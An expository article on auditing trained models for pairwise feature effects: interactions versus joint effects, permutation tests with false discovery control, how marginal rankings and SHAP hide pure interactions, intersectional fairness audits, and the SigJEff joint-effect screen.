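# Screening for Pairwise Effects Before Ranking Single Features: What It Shows and Hides in Audits of Trained Models

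## What an audit of feature pairs asks

A trained model is a function that takes the values of input features, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and level of consciousness, and returns a prediction, such as the risk that the patient dies within six months. A training method (logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees or a neural network, for example) builds the function from past cases. With the more flexible methods, nobody can tell from reading the function why one patient gets a high risk and another a low one, so auditors mostly send in inputs, record the predictions and look for patterns. In a feature-attribution audit, auditors examine which inputs, alone or in combination, drive a trained model's outputs.

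Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, ran audits of this kind on models that predict death or dependency after a stroke from 25 clinical variables. In the main runs, their auditor, the language model GPT-6 Astra, could access the models only by requesting predictions.

Many audits end in a marginal ranking, which orders features by a score computed for each one separately. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines attribution as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature. Whatever two features contribute only in combination is then spread over both of them, as Oh (2026) points out in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, and two features with similar scores may play quite different roles. An audit of pairs looks for the effects that the single scores blend together.

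### Main effects, joint effects and interactions

The main effect of a feature is the part of an outcome or prediction that depends on that feature alone. Two features interact when changing one of them has a different effect at different values of the other. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, show the difference with two small tables of predictions. In this one the features do not interact:

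| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ | Effect of raising $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| $x_1 = 2$ | 90 | 110 | 20 |
| $x_1 = 3$ | 70 | 90 | 20 |

Raising $x_2$ adds 20 in every row. The whole table has the additive form $F(a,b) = c + \alpha(a) + \beta(b)$, with $c = 100$, $\alpha = (0, -10, -30)$ and $\beta = (0, 20)$. The effect of $x_1$ is not a straight line, and it need not be: additivity only requires that the two effects add up. Now change one cell, the last:

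| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ | Effect of raising $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| $x_1 = 2$ | 90 | 110 | 20 |
| $x_1 = 3$ | 70 | 130 | 60 |

No choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives this table, because an additive table must have the same difference in every row. The averages are instructive here. The row means were 110, 100 and 80, and they are now 110, 100 and 100, so someone who looks at $x_1$ alone would conclude that moving from 2 to 3 does nothing. In fact the move lowers the prediction by 20 when $x_2 = 0$ and raises it by 20 when $x_2 = 1$. (A real model has more than two inputs. Each cell then holds the average prediction when the auditor sets the two features to chosen values and leaves the others as observed, and the table is a partial-dependence surface.)

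Whether a table is additive depends on the scale of the prediction. Suppose a motor insurer's model gives a claim rate of 0.10 a year for a baseline driver, 0.20 for a driver with either of two risk factors and 0.40 for a driver with both. The factors interact on the rate itself, since the second adds 0.10 for a driver without the first and 0.20 for a driver with it. On the logarithm of the rate they don't interact, because each factor doubles the rate whether or not the other is present. An auditor therefore has to state the scale. Gao and Sun use the log claim rate for their insurance data, since tariffs are additive on that scale.

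The joint effect of a pair is a broader notion: how well the two features taken together separate the outcomes, whether or not their effects simply add. Cordell (2009), in *Detecting gene-gene interactions that underlie human diseases*, a review of methods from genetics, makes the distinction with a regression formula. For two features coded 0 or 1 and a disease with probability $p$,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_{12}x_1x_2 .$$

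A test for interaction checks whether $b_{12}$ is zero, while a test of the joint effect checks whether $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_{12}$ are all zero. A pair can therefore pass the joint test because of a single main effect.

A large joint effect can also arise with weak main effects and no interaction. Qiao, Liu and Marron (2014), in *Significance Analysis for Pairwise Variable Selection in Classification*, simulated two classes of 50 samples and picked two variables that did not differ significantly between the classes when tested separately. On a scatter plot of both variables, one class lay towards the lower left and the other towards the upper right. A score that just adds the two variables is enough to exploit that pattern. Software that screens for joint effects will return such a pair, and an auditor who reads the output as a list of interactions will mistake the pair for an interaction.

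### The data, the fitted model and the training method

An auditor who asks whether two features interact may want to know whether the interaction exists in the process that produced the data, whether this particular fitted model contains it, or whether the same training method would learn it again from new data. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) make the same distinctions for single features in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*. They note that a decision tree may give a feature zero importance because no split happened to use it, while a tree grown on a slightly different sample may well use it.

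An example adapted from Gao and Sun shows how the answers can differ. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be $-1$ or $1$ with equal chance, and let the true outcome be $2x_1 + x_2$, which is additive. The training method grows a decision tree with only three leaves, so it can split twice. It splits on $x_1$ first, because that feature matters more. Suppose it always uses the second split on $x_2$ where $x_1 = 1$. The tree then predicts $-2$ whenever $x_1 = -1$, and either 1 or 3 when $x_1 = 1$. Raising $x_2$ from $-1$ to $1$ changes the prediction by 0 when $x_1 = -1$ and by 2 when $x_1 = 1$, but it changes the true outcome by 2 in both cases. So the data contain no interaction, the fitted tree contains a clear one, and the method will produce it again from every fresh sample. Collecting more data does not help, because a three-leaf tree that splits on $x_1$ first cannot split on $x_2$ on both sides.

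The answers differ when an interaction comes from noise in the training data. Gao and Sun trained two boosted-tree models on separate parts of a French motor insurance portfolio. Vehicle age and region had the fifth strongest interaction of 36 pairs in one model, but the other model reproduced only 3% of that pattern. The interaction was still part of the first model, so an insurer using that model would have charged customers accordingly. Gao and Sun say that almost any pair will show at least a slight interaction in a fitted model, even one trained on purely additive data.

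Liu and Yang tested how often strong interactions in a model also hold in the outside world. They took the 348 strongest interactions in eight stroke models and checked each in patients who had joined the trial later. They counted an interaction as holding if a regression on those patients gave it the predicted sign, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Only 10% held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. The 10% probably understates the share that were real, because a true but small interaction can easily miss significance among some 7,600 patients. That doesn't explain as easily why the strongest interactions held only slightly more often than random pairs.

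Which of the three matters depends on what the audit is for. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue this for single-feature attributions in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using credit risk and biological discovery as their cases. It seems right for pairs too. If a bank's model turned down an applicant because of an odd combination of inputs, that combination affected the decision even if the model learned it from noise. A biologist looking for genes that work together has no use for a combination learned from noise. A company that retrains its model every month will mostly care about which combinations the training method keeps producing.

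### Permutation tests and false discoveries

Some pair will always have the highest score, so the auditor needs to know how high a score chance alone would give. A permutation test measures this by shuffling the labels. Suppose three loans that defaulted have the values 4, 6 and 9 on some feature, and three that borrowers repaid have 1, 2 and 5. The difference between the two averages is 3.67. If default had nothing to do with the feature, any three of the six loans would be equally likely to have the label "defaulted". There are 20 ways to choose three loans from six, and only the actual set (4, 6 and 9) and the set 5, 6 and 9 give a difference of 3.67 or more. The p-value is the share of arrangements that score at least as high as the actual one, here 2/20, or 0.10.

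The procedure for a pair of features is the same, except that the score measures how far apart the classes lie on both features together. The test's null hypothesis is exchangeability, which means that every reordering of the data is as likely as the observed order. The p-value can never be zero because the observed order is one of the possible orders, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes.

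With more than a handful of cases, there are too many orders to try, so the auditor draws $M$ random shuffles instead. If $b$ of them score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is $(b+1)/(M+1)$, where the 1 added to each count stands for the real order. According to *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022), such a p-value is valid because, when the null hypothesis is true, the chance of getting a p-value of $\alpha$ or less is at most $\alpha$. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Qiao and colleagues use 1,000 shuffles and don't add the 1 to each count, so their simplest p-value can be exactly zero.

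An audit of pairs runs this test once for each pair, and $p$ features form $p(p-1)/2$ pairs. Ten features give 45 pairs, the 25 stroke variables give 300, and 50 features give 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. If no pair has any effect, an auditor who tests 1,225 pairs and reports every one with a p-value of 0.05 or less will still report up to about 61 on average.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes two remedies. One is to control the chance of any false finding, most simply by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here means requiring a p-value of at most about 0.00004. The other is to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among all reported findings. The share in one particular list is the false discovery proportion (FDP). A list of 20 pairs with 3 false ones has an FDP of 0.15, and the FDR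 is the average FDP over many repetitions of the whole audit, with an empty list counting as zero. Because the FDR is an average, an auditor who controls it at 5% can still get a list with a much higher FDP. When no pairwise effect is real, every non-empty list has an FDP of 1, so the FDR equals the chance of reporting at least one pair.

The usual way to control the FDR is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k \times 0.05/1225$, and reports those $k$ pairs. In a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles, no p-value can fall below 1/1001, so the procedure reports either no pairs or at least 25, even if only a few pairs have real effects and those effects are strong. Gao and Sun use a stricter version, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which remains valid however the p-values depend on one another. For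 1,225 pairs, it divides the thresholds by a further 7.7, which raises the minimum from 25 pairs to 189.

A false discovery rate (FDR) of 5% also means little until the auditor says whether the listed interactions describe the data, the trained model or the training method. The three-leaf tree's interaction, for example, is a false finding about the data but a correct one about both the tree and the training method.

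### Features first or pairs first

An auditor can screen pairs of features before or after ranking single features. If the ranking comes first, the auditor keeps the top-ranked features and tests only the pairs among them. Keeping 10 features out of 50 cuts the number of pairs from 1,225 to 45 and raises the significance threshold for a single test from 0.00004 to 0.0011, which makes a weak interaction among those 10 much easier to detect. However, the auditor then never tests any pair that includes a dropped feature.

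Cordell ran into this with genetic data on Crohn's disease, an inflammatory disease of the bowel. To make a search over pairs manageable, she applied a lenient filter, keeping only the genetic variants with a p-value of 0.2 or less when tested singly. This left 89,294 variants, or about four billion pairs, which took 14 days to test on one node of a computer cluster. Another group had used knowledge of biological networks to choose 71,000 pairs out of 125 billion, and had reported an interaction in the same data with a p-value of $10^{-9}$. Neither of its two variants had passed Cordell's filter, so her search could not have found the interaction, whether or not it is genuine.

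The alternative is to screen the pairs first, using a score that is quick enough to compute for all of them. In genetics, the amount of computation is a serious objection to this. It hardly matters for a model with a few dozen inputs, since Gao and Sun tested all 1,225 pairs of 50 features in about four minutes on one graphics processor. The remaining objection is that a longer list of candidates requires a stricter threshold.

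As a compromise for models with many features, Oh ranks each feature by how strongly it interacts with all the others taken together, then scores only the 66 pairs among the top 12. The computation needed for the ranking grows in proportion to the number of features, and a feature with no main effect can still rank near the top.

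## Ranking features one at a time, and the pairs it hides

Which features a marginal ranking drops depends on how the auditor computes the scores. The simplest scores need only the data. With two outcome classes, A and B, a common choice is the two-sample t statistic, which divides the difference between the class averages by the standard error of that difference:

$$t = \frac{\bar x_A - \bar x_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}$$

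Here $\bar x$, $s^2$ and $n$ are the average, the variance and the number of cases in each class. For the six loans in the permutation example, the averages are 6.33 and 2.67 and the variances are 6.33 and 4.33, so $t = 3.67/1.89 = 1.94$. Marginal screening computes this score for every feature and keeps the features whose scores are largest in absolute value. It is quick because each calculation involves only one feature, so 50 features need only 50 calculations.

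That is also why it can fail. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, each $-1$ or $1$ with equal chance, and let the outcome be their product:

| | $x_2 = -1$ | $x_2 = 1$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = -1$ | 1 | $-1$ | 0 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | $-1$ | 1 | 0 |

$x_1$ is $-1$ as often as it is 1, both among the cases with outcome 1 and among those with outcome $-1$. Its t statistic therefore behaves like that of a noise feature, however many cases the auditor collects. Its correlation with the outcome is also zero, because the average of $x_1 \cdot x_1x_2$ is the average of $x_2$, which is zero. Yet $x_1$ and $x_2$ together determine the outcome exactly. An interaction like this, between two features that have no main effects, is called a pure interaction.

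The correlation is exactly zero only because $x_2$ is 1 in half the cases. If $x_2$ were 1 in 60% of cases, the correlation between $x_1$ and the outcome would be 0.2, which is borderline detectable with 100 cases and easy to detect with 1,000. Pure interactions are therefore probably rare in real data. Hornung and Hapfelmeier (2026), in *Unity Forests*, also consider them plausible but less common than interactions accompanied by main effects. One of their examples is a therapy that helps patients with a high body-mass index and harms patients with a low one.

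### Scores computed from a trained model

Suppose now that a model has learned the product perfectly and the auditor scores its inputs. Permutation importance measures the model's error on a set of cases, shuffles one feature's values among the cases while leaving everything else alone, and measures the error again. The increase is the feature's importance. Shuffling $x_1$ flips its sign in about half the cases, and each flip turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, so accuracy falls from 100% to about 50%. The same happens with $x_2$. Both features thus get a high score despite having no main effects. (When inputs are correlated, shuffling has problems of its own, which come up later.)

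One-feature partial dependence gives the opposite result. The auditor sets $x_1$ to a value $a$ in every case and averages the predictions:

$$\mathrm{PD}_1(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(a, x_{i2}) = a \cdot \bar x_2 \approx 0 .$$

The curve is flat, but the prediction for each individual case rises from $-1$ to 1 if $x_2 = 1$ and falls from 1 to $-1$ otherwise. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) calls this loss of information aggregation bias. Oh found a real case of opposite effects in a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on medical insurance charges. For smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, the other features increased the effect of smoking by $7,198 on average, and for smokers below 30 they reduced it by $8,804. A single curve for smoking would average over both groups. The amounts are rough because only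 seven test cases were smokers in the heavier group.

Shapley values, which the widely used SHAP method estimates, split one prediction among the features. Let $v(S)$ be the average prediction when the features in the set $S$ keep the values of the case in question and the others vary as in the data. Add the features to $S$ one at a time and record how much $v$ changes when feature $i$ enters. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that change over all possible orders. With two features there are only two orders:

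$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big] = \tfrac12[0-0] + \tfrac12[x_1x_2 - 0] = \frac{x_1x_2}{2} .$$

By symmetry, $\phi_2$ is also $x_1x_2/2$, so each feature gets half of the prediction, or $1/2$ when the inputs match and $-1/2$ when they differ. Auditors usually rank features by the average absolute size of their Shapley values, which here is $1/2$ for both. The additive model $g = (x_1+x_2)/2$ produces the same ranking, because its Shapley values are $x_1/2$ and $x_2/2$, and their average absolute size is also $1/2$.

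| Score of $x_1$ | Model $x_1x_2$ | Model $(x_1+x_2)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the prediction | 0 | 0.71 |
| Rise of the partial-dependence curve from $-1$ to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Increase in mean squared error after shuffling | 2 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An auditor can still detect some interactions by comparing several of these scores. If the inputs are independent, a feature with a flat partial-dependence curve and a high permutation importance must act through interactions with other features. When the model has more than two inputs, though, none of these scores identifies which features those are.

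### Equal scores, different pairs

Take two models with four independent inputs, each again $-1$ or $1$ with equal chance:

$$A = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4, \qquad B = x_1x_3 + x_2x_4 .$$

In model $A$, $x_1$ interacts with $x_2$, and in model $B$ it interacts with $x_3$. Every score in the table above is the same for all four features in both models. The correlations are zero, the partial-dependence curves are flat, shuffling any feature adds 2 to the mean squared error, and each mean absolute Shapley value is $1/2$. But the models' predictions differ on 4 of the 16 possible inputs, each time by the largest possible amount. For the input $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, $A$ predicts 2 and $B$ predicts $-2$.

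The Shapley values of individual predictions do reflect the difference between $A$ and $B$. For every input, $x_1$ has the same Shapley value as $x_2$ in $A$ and as $x_3$ in $B$. Averaging the absolute values across inputs removes this pattern. In a real model, where most features have main effects and interact with several others, the pattern would be much harder to spot even before averaging, which is why Shapley-based interaction methods score pairs directly.

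Oh measured how often features with similar Shapley values act differently in a model's predictions. He labelled how a feature acted in each prediction, such as on its own or amplified by the other features. In random forests trained on four real datasets, he compared entries (one feature in one prediction) whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%. Depending on the dataset, 45% to 57% of these matched entries had different labels. For two wines, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175, but its interaction component was 0.008 for one wine and 0.078 for the other. The percentages depend on the cutoffs Oh chose between labels, and he used only the roughly one quarter of entries that had a clear label and a relevant effect.

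### Capturing an interaction and detecting it

The examples so far assume that the model has learned the interaction. A decision tree may not learn it, for much the same reason that marginal screening misses it. The usual algorithm picks one split at a time, choosing the one that reduces the error most. In the product example, a split on $x_1$ leaves an average outcome of 0 on both sides, so it doesn't reduce the error, even though a second split on $x_2$ would then give perfect predictions. If splitting on another feature reduces the error even slightly, the tree will tend to split on that feature instead.

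Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, simulated this with six features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome was the sum of four of them, random noise and a product of the other two, $10(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)$. With 500 cases, a tuned random forest had a mean squared error of 0.518, while an interaction forest, whose trees can split on two features at once, had an error of 0.151. A model that captured the four additive features exactly but ignored the product would have an error of about 0.69, so the random forest had probably recovered only part of the product. Even with a million cases, the random forest had a larger error than the interaction forest had with 5,000.

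Wright, Ziegler and König (2016), in *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, distinguished two things people often mean when they say random forests find interactions. A forest *captures* an interaction if its scores identify a feature that acts through an interaction, and *detects* one if they identify the interaction itself. By these definitions, the Shapley values of the product model capture the interaction but don't detect it.

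Wright and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 100 genetic variants each. Two variants formed the pair of interest, five had only main effects on disease risk, and 93 had no effect. The pair affected risk in one of five ways, including one with only an interaction and one in which the two effects added on the log-odds scale. The simulations also varied the effect sizes, how common the variants were, and how many candidate variants a tree could consider at each split. These settings and the five importance scores they compared made 800 scenarios, each run 100 times with forests of 500 trees.

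To test capturing, they compared permutation importance with Gini importance, which adds up how much the splits on a variant improve the separation of sick from healthy people. With moderate effects and equally common variants, Gini importance placed both variants of the pair in the top seven in almost every run. Most of the other top places went to the five variants with main effects. Permutation importance seldom ranked the pair that high, except when both variants had main effects and an interaction in the same direction. With 2,500 variants, both scores did poorly. Winham, Colby and colleagues had already concluded in *SNP interaction detection with Random Forests in high-dimensional genetic data* (2012) that with very many variants, forests effectively identify only those with some main effect.

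Detection went worse. Wright and colleagues tried three scores for pairs. The simplest shuffles both variants at once and records the loss of accuracy. To save computation, they left out every pair with a noise variant, but detection rates were low even though the pair of interest had only 20 competitors. In the moderate setting, all three scores ranked the pair higher when its effects were additive than when it had only an interaction. This makes sense for the shuffling score, because the joint effect it measures includes both main effects. A score that compares the joint importance with the sum of the two single importances did best overall, but strong main effects elsewhere in the data also worsened its performance.

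The simulations behind the good result for Gini importance show little about pure interactions. In the "interaction only" scenarios, a variant had no effect in people without the other variant, but it did have an effect on average. In Wright and colleagues' example risk table, people without the first variant have a 35% risk. If the variants are independent and occur in the usual genetic proportions, the average risk is about 42% for people with one copy of it and 50% for people with two. Marginal screening would have a fair chance of finding this main effect.

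Hornung and Hapfelmeier tested pure interactions directly, using 18 informative features and 50 noise features. Permutation importance reliably ranked the features of a pure interaction above the noise only when the effect was strong and the sample had 1,000 cases. Even then, their median rank was never better than 15. A corrected form of Gini importance did no better than chance at any sample size up to 1,000, which is consistent with main effects having helped it in the earlier study. Rankings were better when one feature in the pair had a main effect, because a tree can split on that feature and then on the other. Hornung and Hapfelmeier's own score, which evaluates the first few splits of a tree together, ranked most features with strong or moderate pure interactions in the top ten. With 100 cases, however, it failed for all kinds of effect.

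Hornung and Boulesteix (2021), in *Interaction Forests*, ranked all 2,278 pairs of 68 features. One of their scores was the average of the two permutation importances, which is what an auditor implicitly uses when picking pairs from the top of a single-feature list. The interaction forest supplied two others, one for interactions that reverse the direction of an effect and one for interactions that change only its strength. These are the median ranks with 500 cases:

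| Pair | Average permutation importance | Score for reversals | Score for changes in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong interaction that reverses the effect, no main effects | 837.5 | 1 | 177 |
| Strong interaction that changes only the strength | 138 | 235 | 1 |
| Strong main effects, no interaction | 1 | 741 | 23.5 |

Ranking by average importance put the pair without an interaction first and the pure interaction below 800 others. The comparison favours the interaction forest, because Hornung and Boulesteix simulated the kinds of interaction that its splits target. Even so, a weak interaction in which one feature changed only the strength of the other's effect had a median rank of 100.5 on the score meant for it, behind the pair without an interaction at 23.5.

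Reading the trees directly does not reliably reveal interactions either. If two features have only main effects, a tree that splits on one should ideally split on the other in the same way in both branches, so any difference between the branches would indicate an interaction. But Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues (2015) point out in *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature* that chance alone makes the branches differ in nearly every tree.

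An auditor needs to know whether the ranking missed the interaction or the forest never learned it. If the forest never learned it, a low importance describes the model correctly, and a better score computed on that model won't recover the pair. An auditor who wants to know whether the interaction is in the data has to analyse the data directly or train a different kind of model.

### Fairness audits of combined groups

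Many fairness audits are marginal rankings in another form. The auditor compares how often a model selects men and women, then how often it selects people of different races, and reports each comparison separately. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show what this can hide. Suppose that race and gender are independent and evenly split, and that a classifier selects exactly the black men and the white women:

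| | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

This is the product example again, with race and gender coded as $-1$ and $1$. Comparing by race alone or by gender alone shows perfect equality, but black women and white men have no chance at all. Real models are unlikely to be this extreme, but Kearns and colleagues found milder violations after applying standard machine learning methods to real datasets. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes experiments from 2019 in which common methods for making models fairer often achieved equality on single attributes but left substantial gaps between groups defined by more than one.

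Checking every combination soon becomes difficult. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes have $2^{18}$, or 262,144, possible combinations. An auditor who can define groups freely can also make any imperfect model look unfair by grouping together the people it misclassified. Kearns and colleagues therefore restrict the search to groups defined by simple rules on the protected attributes. They prove that finding a badly treated group among these is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a standard learning problem with no known method that is fast in every case. Ordinary learning methods often do well on that problem in practice, and the researchers used linear regression to audit a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes.

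With only race and gender, there are few enough combinations to list, and New York City requires auditors of hiring software to do so. According to the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The rule, *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, requires a selection rate and an impact ratio for each category. The impact ratio is a category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. Auditors must calculate it for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the combinations of these, according to *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings. For the classifier above, the ratio would be 1 for each sex and each race taken alone, and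 0 for black women.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews. The law's required categories leave out age and disability, so the audit figures for a tool that rejected mainly older women could still look normal.

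A group defined by two features can fare badly even when the features don't interact. Suppose a tool selects 60% of white men, 50% of white women, 50% of black men and 40% of black women, and the four groups are equally large. Being a woman lowers the rate by 10 points and so does being black, so the two effects add on this scale. The impact ratio is 0.82 (45/55) for women and for black applicants, but 0.67 (40/60) for black women. An auditor who searched only for interactions would find none, although black women are 20 points behind white men.

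## Screening pairs by joint effect: the SigJEff procedure

A screen for joint effects can find pairs like race and gender in the last hiring example, whose effects simply add. Qiao and colleagues built such a screen for genetic data and called it SigJEff ("Significance test of Joint Effect"). It needs a table of features and a label that divides the cases into two classes. If the label is a recorded outcome, such as default or repayment, the results describe the data. An auditor could also use the trained model's decisions as the label, in which case the results would describe the model's behaviour on those cases.

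### The distance between two classes

For a pair of features $i$ and $j$, let $\delta$ hold the two differences between the class averages, and let $\hat\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the two features within the classes. The score of the pair is

$$m_{ij} = \delta^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} \delta .$$

Qiao and colleagues call this the Mahalanobis distance between the classes, although most textbooks use that name for its square root. If both features have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, a correlation of $r$, and class differences of $a$ and $b$, the score becomes

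$$m = \frac{a^2 + b^2 - 2rab}{1 - r^2} .$$

Suppose that both differences are small, with $a = b = 0.3$. The score then depends heavily on the correlation:

| | $m$ | Cases the best rule gets right | p-value with 50 cases per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature alone | 0.09 | 56% | 0.14 |
| Both, $r = 0.8$ | 0.10 | 56% | 0.29 |
| Both, $r = 0$ | 0.18 | 58% | 0.11 |
| Both, $r = -0.8$ | 0.90 | 68% | below 0.0001 |

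(The last two columns assume normally distributed features, equally common classes and a sample that shows exactly these differences.)

The pattern follows from the variance of the sum $x_1 + x_2$, which is $2 + 2r$, while the sum's class difference is 0.6 whatever the correlation. With $r = -0.8$, the random variation in one feature mostly cancels that in the other, so the variance falls to 0.4 and the ratio $0.6^2/0.4$ is 0.9. With $r = 0.8$, the second feature mostly repeats the first and the variance is 3.6. In general, $m$ is the highest ratio of squared class difference to variance that any weighted sum of the two features can reach. If $a$ and $b$ had opposite signs here, a positive correlation would raise $m$ and a negative one would lower it.

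The two variables on Qiao and colleagues' scatter plot had separate p-values of 0.23 and 0.43, and the simulated correlation between neighbouring variables was $-0.8$. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a joint p-value below 0.01.

One of the features need not differ between the classes. If $b = 0$, the score is $a^2/(1-r^2)$, so a correlation of 0.8 in either direction makes it 2.8 times as large as it would be with no correlation. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. Let $x_1$ be the class signal plus some noise, and let $x_2$ be the same noise without the signal. $x_2$ alone can't distinguish the classes, but $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the class exactly. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable, although *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that the older definitions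 partly contradict one another.

Wilming and colleagues derived how explanation methods treat such a feature in the best linear classifier. Permutation importance, for example, gives $x_2$ a score above zero whenever it is correlated with $x_1$. The score correctly shows that the classifier uses $x_2$, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude from it that the classes differ on $x_2$.

### Why a high score need not mean an interaction

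All of these pairs can have a high score without any interaction. Fan, Kong and colleagues (2015), in *Innovated Interaction Screening for High-Dimensional Nonlinear Classification*, give the best classification rule for two normally distributed classes:

$$Q(z) = \tfrac12\, z^\top\big(\Sigma_2^{-1} - \Sigma_1^{-1}\big) z + \delta^\top z + \zeta ,$$

where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, $\zeta$ is a constant and $\delta$ is now a vector of weights. The rule assigns a case to class 1 if $Q(z)$ is positive. Products such as $z_1z_2$ appear only in the first term, which vanishes when the classes have the same covariance matrix. What remains is a weighted sum. The pair with $m = 0.9$ is therefore perfectly additive on the log-odds scale, and the coefficient $b_{12}$ in Cordell's regression would be zero. Qiao and colleagues themselves say that selecting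 joint effects is different from selecting interactions, and that their score implicitly assumes a linear boundary between the classes.

The score can also miss a strong interaction. Suppose both features average zero in both classes, but their correlation is 0.8 in one class and $-0.8$ in the other. Then $\delta$ and $m$ are both zero, yet the sign of $x_1x_2$ identifies the correct class in about 80% of cases, compared with 68% for the best rule on the pair with $m = 0.9$. Fan and colleagues simulated a similar problem with 200 features, in which the classes had equal averages and different covariances. Two linear classifiers were wrong in about 50% of cases, no better than guessing, while a method that included interactions was wrong in 26%. A later section describes tests that compare the correlations themselves.

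Many other screens have this limitation. According to *On Exact Feature Screening in Ultrahigh-dimensional Binary Classification* (2022), most existing methods detect only differences in the distributions of single features. SigJEff detects somewhat more because it accounts for correlation, but it still needs a difference in averages on at least one feature of the pair.

### From scores to a ranked list

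The full procedure for $d$ features has four steps:

1. Compute $m_{ij}$ for all $d(d-1)/2$ pairs, using the real labels.
2. Take the pair with the highest score, remove every other pair that contains either of its features, take the highest remaining pair, and continue until the features run out. This greedy partition leaves $d/2$ pairs that have no feature in common.
3. Shuffle the class labels 1,000 times. After each shuffle, recompute the scores of these $d/2$ pairs only.
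4. Compute a p-value for each pair, sort the pairs by p-value and cut the list at a chosen false discovery rate or wherever the research budget runs out.

(The published algorithm prints "argmin" in step 2, and its formulas for the p-value use the inverse of the normal distribution function. The surrounding text makes clear that the highest score and the ordinary distribution function are meant.)

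With 500 features, the partition cuts 124,750 pairs to 250. Qiao and colleagues included it in SigJEff to save computation and to avoid testing many overlapping pairs whose scores are strongly correlated. In an audit, the partition can hide joint effects because it gives each feature only one partner. If age matters jointly with both income and occupation, the list can show at most one of those pairs. The partition is older than SigJEff. *Applications of gene pair methods in clinical research* describes the same selection rule, with a different score, in work that Bø and a colleague published in 2002.

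Shuffling the labels also departed from an earlier design. *Weighted Distance Weighted Discrimination and Pairwise Variable Selection for Classification* (Qiao, 2010) described SigJEff as a permutation test within classes, which generally tests a different null hypothesis.

Qiao and colleagues offer three p-values. The empirical one is the usual share of shuffles without the added 1, so every pair that beats all 1,000 shuffles gets a zero, and pairs at zero can't be ranked against one another. For such cases they suggest fitting a normal distribution to the shuffled scores:

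$$p = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{m - \text{mean of shuffled } m}{\text{standard deviation of shuffled } m}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. A robust version replaces the mean by the median and the standard deviation by the median absolute deviation.

These fitted p-values are fine for breaking ties, but they are much too small to use as error rates, a problem Qiao and colleagues do not mention. Multiplying $m$ by $n_An_B/(n_A+n_B)$, which is 25 for two classes of 50, gives a standard statistic, Hotelling's $T^2$. When a pair has no effect and the classes are large, the chance that $T^2$ exceeds $x$ is about $e^{-x/2}$. This distribution has a much longer right tail than a normal one, so the fitted p-values for large $T^2$ are too small. A $T^2$ of 6 has a true p-value of 0.05, but the normal fit gives 0.02 and the robust fit about 0.0006.

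The same reasoning suggests that sorting by p-value gives nearly the same order as sorting by $m$, because $m$ has nearly the same distribution under shuffling for every pair. The shuffles are mostly useful for deciding where to cut the list.

### Results on simulated data

Qiao and colleagues compared SigJEff with a marginal ranking called SAM, which scores genes with a modified t statistic, and with the lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero. They simulated 50 cases per class with either 500 or 5,000 variables, and ran each setting 100 times. Only the first 50 variables differed between the classes, and the difference shrank from the first to the fiftieth.

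In one setting, neighbouring variables had a correlation of $-0.8$. With 500 variables, SigJEff found more of the real ones than SAM at every list length, and more than the lasso on lists of fewer than 16 variables. The lasso had a lower false discovery proportion only on longer lists, where about 40% of the selected variables were false anyway. With 5,000 variables, SigJEff did better than both throughout. At the same false discovery proportion, classifiers trained on SigJEff's variables also made fewer errors than those trained on SAM's.

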